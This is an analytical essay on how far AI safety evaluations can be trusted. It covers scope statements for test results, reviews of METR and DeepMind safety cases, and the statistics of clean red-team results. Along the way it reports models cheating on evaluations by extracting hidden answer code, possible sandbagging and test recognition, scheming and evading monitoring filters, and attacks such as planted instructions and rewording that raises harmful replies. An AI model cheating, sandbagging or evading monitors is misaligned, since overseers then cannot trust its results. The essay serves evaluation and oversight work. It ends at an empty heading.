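Schurz takes many exclusive clauses to mean "normally". On his reading, "birds can normally fly" implies that most birds can fly, which people can check by counting. He bases this implication on evolution, since creatures that often strayed from their normal states would have died out. Wolfgang Spohn defines normal conditions as the ones that usually obtain in our small region of space and time. Hooke's law, by which a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds for well-made springs handled with the usual care.

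For the insurer, this would mean sampling its ordinary e-mail and reporting how often the replies are harmful. That rate is useful, but Schurz's reason for trusting what is normal doesn't apply, because a newly modified assistant has no long history of selection keeping it harmless. Attackers also create abnormal conditions on purpose, and rare failures matter more here. An assistant that gives one harmful reply in 10,000 is normally harmless, but a company that uses it to answer 300,000 e-mails a year will still send about 30 harmful replies.

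Earman and Roberts consider a stricter meaning of a ceteris paribus law, under which nobody can systematically produce violations using the techniques of the relevant science. This condition covers attackers. A single reliable jailbreak would make "ceteris paribus, this assistant gives no harmful advice" false, even if hardly any customer would think of using it.

### Doing without the clause

Earman and colleagues think there are no ceteris paribus laws to analyse, because nobody could test one. Suppose that, other things being equal, all Fs are Gs, and that this thing is an F. It does not follow that it is a G, or even that it probably is, because other things may not be equal and nobody has said how likely that is. A tester can add the premise that other things are equal. If there is a way to check this premise, it can replace the vague clause, and the law becomes an ordinary one. Otherwise,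 the test isn't genuine.

They accept that such statements can be useful. They suggest treating a cancer specialist's statement that smoking causes cancer, ceteris paribus, as shorthand for precise findings, such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and the effect of compounds in smoke on cells in the laboratory. In the same way, "the assistant is safe, other things being equal" may be shorthand for the 520 prompts, the system prompt used and the absence of a browser. A regulator should ask for those details, which make the clause unnecessary.

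Lange would reply that the details need interpreting too. The insurer's test covered e-mails to an assistant with no web access. If a customer pastes the text of a web page into an e-mail, the insurer can't tell from the phrase "no web access" whether the test covered that case. The insurer can reduce this problem by explaining why it excluded web access. If it did so because strangers might plant instructions in a page, the pasted text is excluded too.

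### Claims that hold over a named range

Woodward (2002), in *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law*, also wants to replace the clause. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* recounts his example of a drug that causes recovery from a type of tumour. "Everyone with this tumour who takes the drug recovers" is false, but doctors don't need to add a clause to make it true. They can run a randomised trial to find out whether more patients recover with the drug than without it.

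Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock ask over which changes a generalisation would continue to hold. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls this range the generalisation's *domain of invariance*. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, holds over a wide range of conditions but fails at extremely high pressures, where the forces between molecules become important. Scientists can use a law before they know exactly where it fails, as they did with Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism.

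Some changes test a generalisation much better than others. Woodward imagines that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. That generalisation would have held whatever the position of Mars or the leadership of China, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. Woodward's test uses *interventions* on the factors the generalisation is about. An intervention changes one factor in a way that can affect the other only through that change. For example, to find out whether a falling barometer causes storms, someone could fix the needle at randomly chosen readings and watch the weather.

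For an evaluator, this means changing things that could plausibly produce harm, such as the wording, the language or the length of the exchange. Getting harmless replies after the insurer changes its logo shows little. The evaluator should also try removing the safeguards. Woodward discusses the statement that men who regularly take birth control pills don't get pregnant, which is true but explains nothing because the pills make no difference. If the 520 prompts got harmless replies even without the safety instructions, the pass would be no evidence that those instructions work.

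Woodward's definition strictly applies only to claims about how one thing changes with another, which "the replies are always harmless" is not. The insurer could come closer to such a claim by saying that, with the original weights and system prompt and without web access or memory, the assistant answers ordinary e-mails and declines harmful requests on the tested topics when each arrives as a single e-mail in English. An assistant that returned 520 blank replies would fail this standard because it would not answer the ordinary e-mails.

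This claim avoids both sides of the dilemma. It covers only the assistant without a browser, so harmful replies from the assistant with one don't make it false. It isn't empty either, because a single harmful reply to an English e-mail on a tested topic would refute it. The insurer couldn't blame interference for that reply, because it named the conditions in advance. If the insurer expects occasional failures even under those conditions, it should claim a low failure rate rather than no failures.

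According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange objects that Woodward and Hitchcock's standard for invariance is too weak, because a generalisation can meet it by holding for as few as two values of a variable under intervention. By that standard, an insurer could reword one prompt once and call its result invariant. Woodward and Hitchcock reply, in effect, that invariance comes in degrees. A regulator therefore learns little from the word "invariant" unless the insurer also states the range over which the result holds.

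Stating the range of conditions in which a claim holds does not show what happens outside that range. Physicists expect general relativity to fail at distances below the Planck length, which is extremely small. Woodward points out that adding "above the Planck length" to the theory would not show what happens below it. Likewise, adding "without web access" to a safety claim gives no information about whether the assistant is safe with web access.

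The tests also leave gaps inside the range, because the 520 prompts are only a sample of the e-mails it covers. Combinations need their own tests, because causes in even moderately complex systems usually interact. The assistant may pass with a browser alone and with a memory alone but still fail with both, for instance by storing a planted instruction and acting on it a week later.

A factor that nobody named may also have stayed constant throughout the test. For example, the assistant may have recognised every prompt as a test. A customer's e-mail can then meet every condition in the claim and still get a harmful reply, and the insurer would learn from a customer that its claim was false.

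The insurer can make the claim less likely to be false by narrowing it, but this also makes it less useful. Cartwright complains that ceteris paribus laws, if true, "cover only those few cases where the conditions are right". A claim about only the 520 prompts, sent again to the same configuration, would be close to certain, but it would not cover the other e-mails that customers will write.

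## Writing down what an evaluation result covers

A claim with named conditions is useful to a regulator only if the insurer writes the conditions down before anything goes wrong. A *scope statement* is the document for this. In it, the testers record what they tested and how, what they take the result to show, and what would void it. The insurer might prefer to publish something shorter:

*Our assistant passed extensive adversarial testing and is safe for customer use.*

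That sentence may well be true on the day of release, but if the insurer later added a browser, readers couldn't tell from it that the 520 prompts had been given to an assistant without one. A full statement has more fields, each of which prevents a different mistake.

### What the testers did

The testers should first record the exact configuration they tested. Otherwise readers may think the result applies to a different system. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR did not specify which model in that family it had tested. Lucas Sato of METR later confirmed in an online comment that it was gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that the report should have included this.

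They should also state whether the model had its safeguards on. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that some companies' published reports leave this unclear. Meta, for example, wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its model Llama 3.1. Readers cannot tell whether Meta tested the model with or without its trained refusals. The difference matters here because Meta publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Even an explicit label can mislead. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models in them still refused requests.

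Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results both before and after they add safeguards, because each combination of results points to a different decision:

| | Refuses dangerous requests | Complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | Perhaps safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Controlled access only, with the weights kept secure | No release until the safeguards improve |

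The researchers tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refuse. They turned these into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the questions, but o1 complied with 10–15% of the unsafe requests and GPT-4o with 50%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have treated the two models alike. These figures mainly illustrate the method. The researchers call their cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work.

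Either good result may be enough by itself for a single release, but Bowen and colleagues argue that companies still need the other to plan for more capable models and for when someone breaks the safeguards. Even for a single release, the developer must name the version it tested, because a reader who mistakes a refusal for an inability will think the model is harmless when an attacker uses it.

The *Tools and memory* field needs an entry even when the answer is "none". If it is left blank, readers may assume the testers tried everything the product can do, and an engineer who later adds a browser has nothing to check the change against.

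The statement also needs a record of *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can or will do. Without it, a low score could mean either a weak model or weak testing. METR reported in November 2025 that it gave OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and that going beyond 5 million helped only modestly. A reader can conclude that a larger token budget would probably not have changed the result much. METR also tried OpenAI's scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools), which seemed to do worse than its own.

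The same record should include the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the margin of error. The scoring rule can change a result greatly, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol's was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Readers given only one of them, without the scoring rule, could not have known how much it depended on the way cheating was scored.

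### What the result covers

The 520 prompts imitated users who can only send an e-mail. The insurer's own engineers can change the system prompt, and someone who stole the weights could do much more. If the insurer doesn't record which users the test assumed and what access they had, somebody may apply the result to people with more access.

Testers also have to name the *harm* they looked for and how severe it must be to count. OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation describes tests of whether the model complies with requests for content that the company's policies disallow, such as hateful content or illicit advice. These harms are clearly defined, but OpenAI chose them for its own purposes. A pass gives an insurer no evidence about whether its assistant will give customers wrong advice about their coverage, which may be the most likely way for the assistant to harm them.

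METR carefully states what its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covers. It considered two main dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can get and defend the resources to run independently of people. It names risks it did not assess, including misuse and persuasion. It also notes that it assessed sabotage inside AI companies for GPT-5 but not for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so readers don't assume the newer report covers everything the older one did.

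A result also needs a *period of validity*, or people will keep citing it after the facts have changed. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR limited its finding about the AI agents that companies use internally to agents "at the time of our assessment". METR found that these agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust, and it expected this to change substantially within months.

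The last field lists the *changes that void the result*. Without this list, whoever makes a change decides alone whether it matters. Anthropic has tried to settle in advance which later models a conclusion covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. In February 2026 it made a claim about "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". Applying "less capable" requires an agreed measure of capability, since a model can be weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task.

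### A statement for the insurer's assistant

With a few invented details, the insurer's full statement could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version 3.2 with the system prompt of 4 May; one e-mail in, one reply out |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals and safety instructions on; no test without them |
| Tools and memory | None. Strangers could plant instructions in a web page, so text pasted from a page also falls outside the test |
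| Effort and scoring | Three testers, two weeks, 520 English prompts, each sent once; two people read every reply, and a blank reply counted as a failure |
| Users and access | Anyone who can e-mail the company; no access to the prompt or the weights |
| Harm | Usable instructions for fraud or violence. Not tested: wrong advice about insurance cover, leaks of customer data |
| Period | Six months from the test |
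| Void if | The weights, system prompt or language change; the assistant gets any tool or a memory; a customer receives a harmful reply of the tested kind |

The insurer could then claim that, under these conditions, the assistant rarely gives anyone usable instructions for fraud or violence. When the insurer's engineers add the browser, they can see that the result no longer covers the product. Unlike the one-sentence version, the table also shows that nobody tested whether the assistant gives customers correct advice about their insurance, so the insurer knows what to test next.

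An insurer that buys its model from a developer cannot fill in every field alone. It may not know how the developer trained the model or whether the developer has since changed it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases. AI developers don't currently supply one.

### Assumptions that testers cannot check

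Even a specialist tester such as METR depends on the developer for some facts. If OpenAI's training had encouraged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide information, METR's results could have been misleading. METR therefore published a table of five assumptions behind its conclusion, each beside a summary of what OpenAI had told it. On training, OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning. On sabotage, it said it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work. METR wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements".

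A reader can use this table to look for undercutting defeaters. An example would be OpenAI later disclosing that its training had in fact taught the model to hide its reasoning.

METR had introduced an "assurance checklist" of this kind for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. But METR redacted details of the checklist from its public post, as Sato confirmed, so outsiders could not judge the answers. The later table discloses more, although one row records only that OpenAI shared confidential information.

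METR's conclusion for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had a time limit, because it relied on a six-month projection. METR projected that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026, and it used 20 hours as a rough upper bound. The projection excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power. METR's next report on an OpenAI model, in June 2026, covered GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard scoring gave 11 hours, below the projected figure, but the other two scoring methods gave figures far above the upper bound. Anyone still citing the November conclusion by then was relying on an expired forecast and on a measure that no longer gave a clear answer.

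METR drew a narrow conclusion about Sol. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. It also noted that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether later models have really stopped misbehaving or have only become better at evading monitoring. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Any scope statement should disclose whether the developer could block publication, because a favorable result is less informative if the developer could have suppressed an unfavorable one.

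### Declaring assumptions and justifying them

METR chose to publish its assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to do so. They list three assumptions that someone makes when concluding from poor performance on test tasks that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities:

- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm.
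- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three when the danger is human misuse. Experts can study what malicious people would try, and they can work with a version of the model that has no safety training, which gives them an advantage over attackers who have only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify all three when the danger is a model acting on its own, because the model might find a route to harm that no person has thought of, or deliberately do badly in the test.

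Predictions about future models need seven further assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart judge that nobody can robustly justify this assumption, because no method can predict whether there will be a gap between the warning signs and the ability, or how large it will be.

Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt development if a developer leaves out the list of assumptions or if outside experts find its justifications inadequate. METR's table would meet only half of this standard, since it states the assumptions but METR relies on OpenAI's word for much of the justification. The rule is severe because, by Barnett and Thiergart's own account, no developer can yet justify the assumptions for models that act autonomously. Bowen and colleagues prefer to treat evaluation results as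 lower bounds on what a model can do, and to keep a safety margin. A regulator that shares their view could still demand the list to learn what the developer is assuming.

Reporting standards for evaluations are less demanding. In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a checklist of the details that outside reviewers need. The argument for such a checklist is that it lets more experts find faults in the methods. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), also asks evaluators to state the contexts of use that a result should inform. In 2026 SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, published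 principles that expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The principles are meant to keep assessments independent and transparent.

### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has published a full safety case, which outsiders have analyzed in detail. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues, includes an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

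They first argue that to sabotage the company from inside, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They then use five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have the abilities it would need.

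Phuong and colleagues list many weak points in their work. The tests may be too hard or too specific to show much about real sabotage. The model may have done badly on purpose, and better scaffolding might bring out more ability. They had few human participants to compare it with, and they call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They accept that companies may oversee AI less closely than they oversee people, partly for economic reasons, and that a model can act too fast for human overseers. They still expected the case to hold in the near future, and they released the tests for others to use.

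Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Like the engineers at BlackBerry QNX, they set out to show that the system was not safe.

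They soon found that several fields were missing or vague:

- **System.** The main claim is about "AI model X", which could mean the model alone or the whole system around it. The reviewers drew up their own description of a deployed system, with eleven components, and concluded that DeepMind had tested only one of them.
- **Setting.** "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail.
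- **Severe harm.** The paper has no definition. The reviewers adopted their own: losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.
- **Duration.** The case covers "immediate successors" within four months but has no measurable test of when it expires. Meanwhile, DeepMind is trying to improve skills such as planning, which make a model more useful and also help it to be stealthy.

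The reviewers cite two accidents to show that severe harm does not require great stealth, but nobody can settle whether these are counterexamples until DeepMind defines severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, which might exclude even the CrowdStrike crash.

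For each claim, the reviewers then asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave grades rather than numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks measure the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
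| The model does poorly on the tasks | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability it would need in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The grades in the bottom row are low partly because nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness pose the same problem, in which the model must notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model with good situational awareness could still fail them because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. Most of the tests also last a single session, so they don't measure what a model with a memory might learn about its situation over weeks of use. The best evidence on stealth came from two tests, one that required the model to cover its tracks and another that required it to get past a monitoring filter. A different test gave contrary evidence, since current models swayed people's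 decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

These grades are the judgement of two team members, who found the exercise valuable but its output not directly useful. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. They praise the case as unusually explicit and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. But the difference between moderate and weak confirmation doesn't depend much on who does the grading. DeepMind tested a model on particular tasks and made a claim about a deployment, and its own caveats describe much of the gap between the two. The reviewers suggest that DeepMind narrow the main claim to harm from scheming in a stated setting, or add arguments for the rest.

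### Whether long statements protect developers

A sceptic may reply that scope statements mainly protect the companies that write them. A developer could list so many conditions that almost every failure falls outside them, and busy customers won't read the list. Barrett and colleagues give this worry some support. They warn that a safety case or system card may no longer show that anybody understands the system, because teams work under time pressure and can have AI write the documents. One of their warning signs is an argument that becomes coherent only after its writers narrow the boundary of the system.

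Stating a claim's scope clearly also does not make the claim true. Anthropic named the models covered by its February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Still, a company without a scope statement can make the same excuses, and can invent them after the harm. If it publishes its exclusions before release, a regulator can compare them with the product. If an insurer sells an assistant with a browser, relying on a test that excludes browsers, its scope statement records the mismatch. The statement protects the insurer only if nobody makes that comparison, so a regulator should require a line at the top of the statement listing every difference between the tested configuration and the released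 one.

The length of the write-up is a harder problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) divides biological safety results into three levels. The public gets the main findings and limitations, trusted networks get the full threat models and detailed methods, and specific vulnerabilities stay private. This shortens what most people have to read and keeps dangerous details from attackers, but customers have to trust whoever sees the rest.

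Barrett and colleagues would instead test the reader. The decision-maker would sign a statement that they understand the case well enough, list what they don't understand, and say whether the decision depends on it. They might also have to defend the case without AI help, or find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI. Barrett and colleagues have designed these tests but not yet tried them on anyone.

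The list of changes that void the result can work even if hardly anyone reads the full statement. The insurer can build this list into its release software. An engineer who switches on web access then gets a warning that the safety result no longer applies, and can't ship the change until someone has repeated the test or signed to accept the risk.

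## Calculating how much a clean result is worth

Even if a regulator accepts the insurer's entire scope statement, the regulator must still work out what 520 harmless replies show about how often the assistant will do harm. The calculation is simplest if the 520 prompts are a random sample of the e-mails the claim covers, which real test prompts seldom are. It also requires the trials to be independent, so that each e-mail has the same chance p of getting a harmful reply regardless of the other results.

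### The rule of three

If each reply is harmless with probability 1 − p, all n replies in a test are harmless with probability

P(no harm in n trials) = (1 − p)^n

The higher the harm rate, the more surprising a clean result would be. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring, and call it the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

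p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n for all but small tests. This shortcut, the *rule of three*, gives 3/520, or 0.58%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* One of their examples, retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, is a contrast agent for medical imaging that had caused no bad reactions in 167 patients. The true rate of such reactions could still be as high as 1.8%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) repeated the advice for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 patients.

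The insurer can therefore reject harm rates above 0.57%, by the usual standard, but many lower rates would still be unacceptable. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a system with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass a test of this size about 59% of the time (0.999^520). A system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time.

If the assistant's true rate is 1 in 1,000, it will send about 1,000 harmful replies in its first million e-mails. At 300,000 e-mails a year, it will reach a million in a little over three years. If the true rate is at the upper bound of 0.57%, it will send about 5,700 harmful replies in that time.

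The bound is a worst case, so it is a mistake to use it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors* warns that a figure chosen for caution may lead to worse decisions later. Suppose the insurer's old chatbot has a measured harm rate of 0.3%. If the insurer took the 0.57% bound as the new assistant's harm rate, it would keep the old chatbot, even if the new assistant is probably safer.

A best estimate of the harm rate requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, the expected rate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), which is 0.19% for the insurer. Another standard way to represent ignorance gives about half that. Because these assumptions give different estimates, the article recommends starting from real information, which for the insurer could be the harm rates of similar assistants.

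### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

To work out how far a clean result should move belief, Kaur compares an unsafe harm rate, p₁, with an acceptable one, p₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the unsafe rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

Λ = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^n

Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe by the ratio Λ gives the odds after a clean result. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim.

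With 520 trials, an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should give the acceptable rate a probability of 0.56 after a clean result. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability rises to 0.93. A clean result from 520 trials is therefore much weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rare.

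The ratio also depends on what harm rate counts as acceptable. If a system that does harm 1 time in 1,000 is compared with one that never does harm, the ratio is 0.59 and the probability rises to 0.63. Anyone who publishes a likelihood ratio should state the two harm rates it compares.

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed for a chosen ratio. Kaur's figures, again with an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, are:

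| What a clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Give an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many trials. The insurer's test has enough trials to meet the top three standards at a rate of 1 in 100, but none of them at 1 in 1,000.

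Which row applies depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one for no reason. Releasing the system is the better choice once the odds that it is unsafe fall to 1/L or less. If O is the odds before the test, the clean result must have a ratio of at most

τ = 1 / (L × O)

A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds that the assistant is unsafe, needs a ratio of 0.01. In that row, at the bottom of the table, 520 trials are too few in every column. If the regulator instead starts from odds of 1 to 10, a ratio of 0.1 is sufficient, and 520 trials are enough for a harm rate of 1 in 100. A company that is confident in its product can reduce the required testing by starting from lower odds, so the regulator should ask what that confidence is based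 on.

Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, 520 clean replies carry 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful reply among the 520. But both results then favour the acceptable rate, because an unsafe system would be expected to give about five harmful replies and an acceptable one between two and three. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, a single harmful reply favours the unsafe rate instead, and it is stronger evidence than a clean result. It multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by only 1.3.

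Very rare harms require more trials than testers can realistically run. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe once the unsafe rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has good figures. For any category of harm that is this rare, Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

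Testers can make the counted event more common by scoring more strictly, such as by counting borderline replies as harmful. A clean result is then stronger evidence about borderline replies, but it is stronger evidence about severe replies only if a system that avoids borderline replies also avoids severe ones.

### Related prompts and repeated attempts

Testers often produce a large set of prompts by rewording a small number of templates. If the assistant refuses to explain how to fake a burglary, it will probably also refuse nine rewordings of the request, so the ten refusals are worth fewer than ten independent trials. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

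design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If the insurer's 520 prompts come in families of 10 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. That is below the 299 needed to keep the chance of passing under 5% for a system with a harm rate of 1 in 100. With families of 25, the effective sample size falls to about 153. Kaur treats these figures as approximations and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation for an exact bound.

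Testers should measure the correlation, because a small change in wording sometimes makes a harmful answer much more or less likely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Microsoft's model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of answering it harmfully, but 19% when the request was reworded to ask how such beliefs could be "most potently spread".

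Testers get the best estimate of the average harm rate by using a new prompt for each trial, as the insurer did. But an attacker can send one promising request repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts will succeed.

Angell and colleagues found many such requests when they put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of the requests. The insurer's rate of 0.57% is therefore a bound on the average over requests, and does not limit what a persistent attacker could get from the worst one.

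A report can also mix up the two kinds of count. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response from the card, even though responses are what users receive.

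### Skilled red-teaming

Expert attackers can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss. To weigh a campaign in which they found none, Kaur replaces the two harm rates with two success rates. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign gets harm from an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it gets what the graders count as harm from a safe one. The ratio after n failed campaigns is

Λ = ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))^n

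Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which raises the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence at an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. Two failed campaigns divide the odds that the system is unsafe by 81.

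Suppose the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe systems, perhaps because the graders count facts from any encyclopedia as harmful help. The ratio is then 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and one failed campaign raises the probability of safety only from 0.5 to 0.6. Five failed campaigns divide the odds that the system is unsafe by just 7.6, less than one failure of the more discriminating campaign does. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe systems, its failure is no evidence of safety.

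Red-teamers often advertise their *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that work. The rate against unsafe systems is 90% in all three cases, so it isn't enough to determine how much a failed attack supports the claim that a system is safe. That also depends on the success rate against safe systems.

Each campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each a response to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker who starts again without having seen the first one's work. The 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Claude Fable 5.1 therefore amount to far fewer than 6,500 trials. Kaur considers counting messages as trials the most likely way to misuse the formula in the evaluator's favour.

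To measure q₁, testers need a *reference model* known to be unsafe. The developer could fine-tune a copy of the insurer's assistant to help with fraud and ask the red-teamers to attack it without telling them which copy it is. If they get harmful instructions from it in nine campaigns out of ten, their failure to get any from the real assistant is informative. If they fail against the reference model too, they have learned only that their method doesn't work. This check would also expose a broken test, like the one in which the scoring program counted 520 blank replies as harmless, because the reference model would pass it.

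According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report how often attacks on them succeed. Even a published rate may be too high to apply to the real system. Nine successes in ten campaigns are consistent with a true rate as low as 55%, and at that rate, with a q₀ of 0.1, a failed campaign only halves the odds. A reference model with all its refusals removed may also be much easier to attack than a system with one hidden weakness. And if the real system behaves better because it recognises the test, the rate measured on the reference model will be too high.

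Measuring q₀ is even harder because it requires a system already known to be safe. If testers can at least put an upper bound on q₀, they can use that bound to get a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence is.

### Whether a test can show that a model lacks an ability

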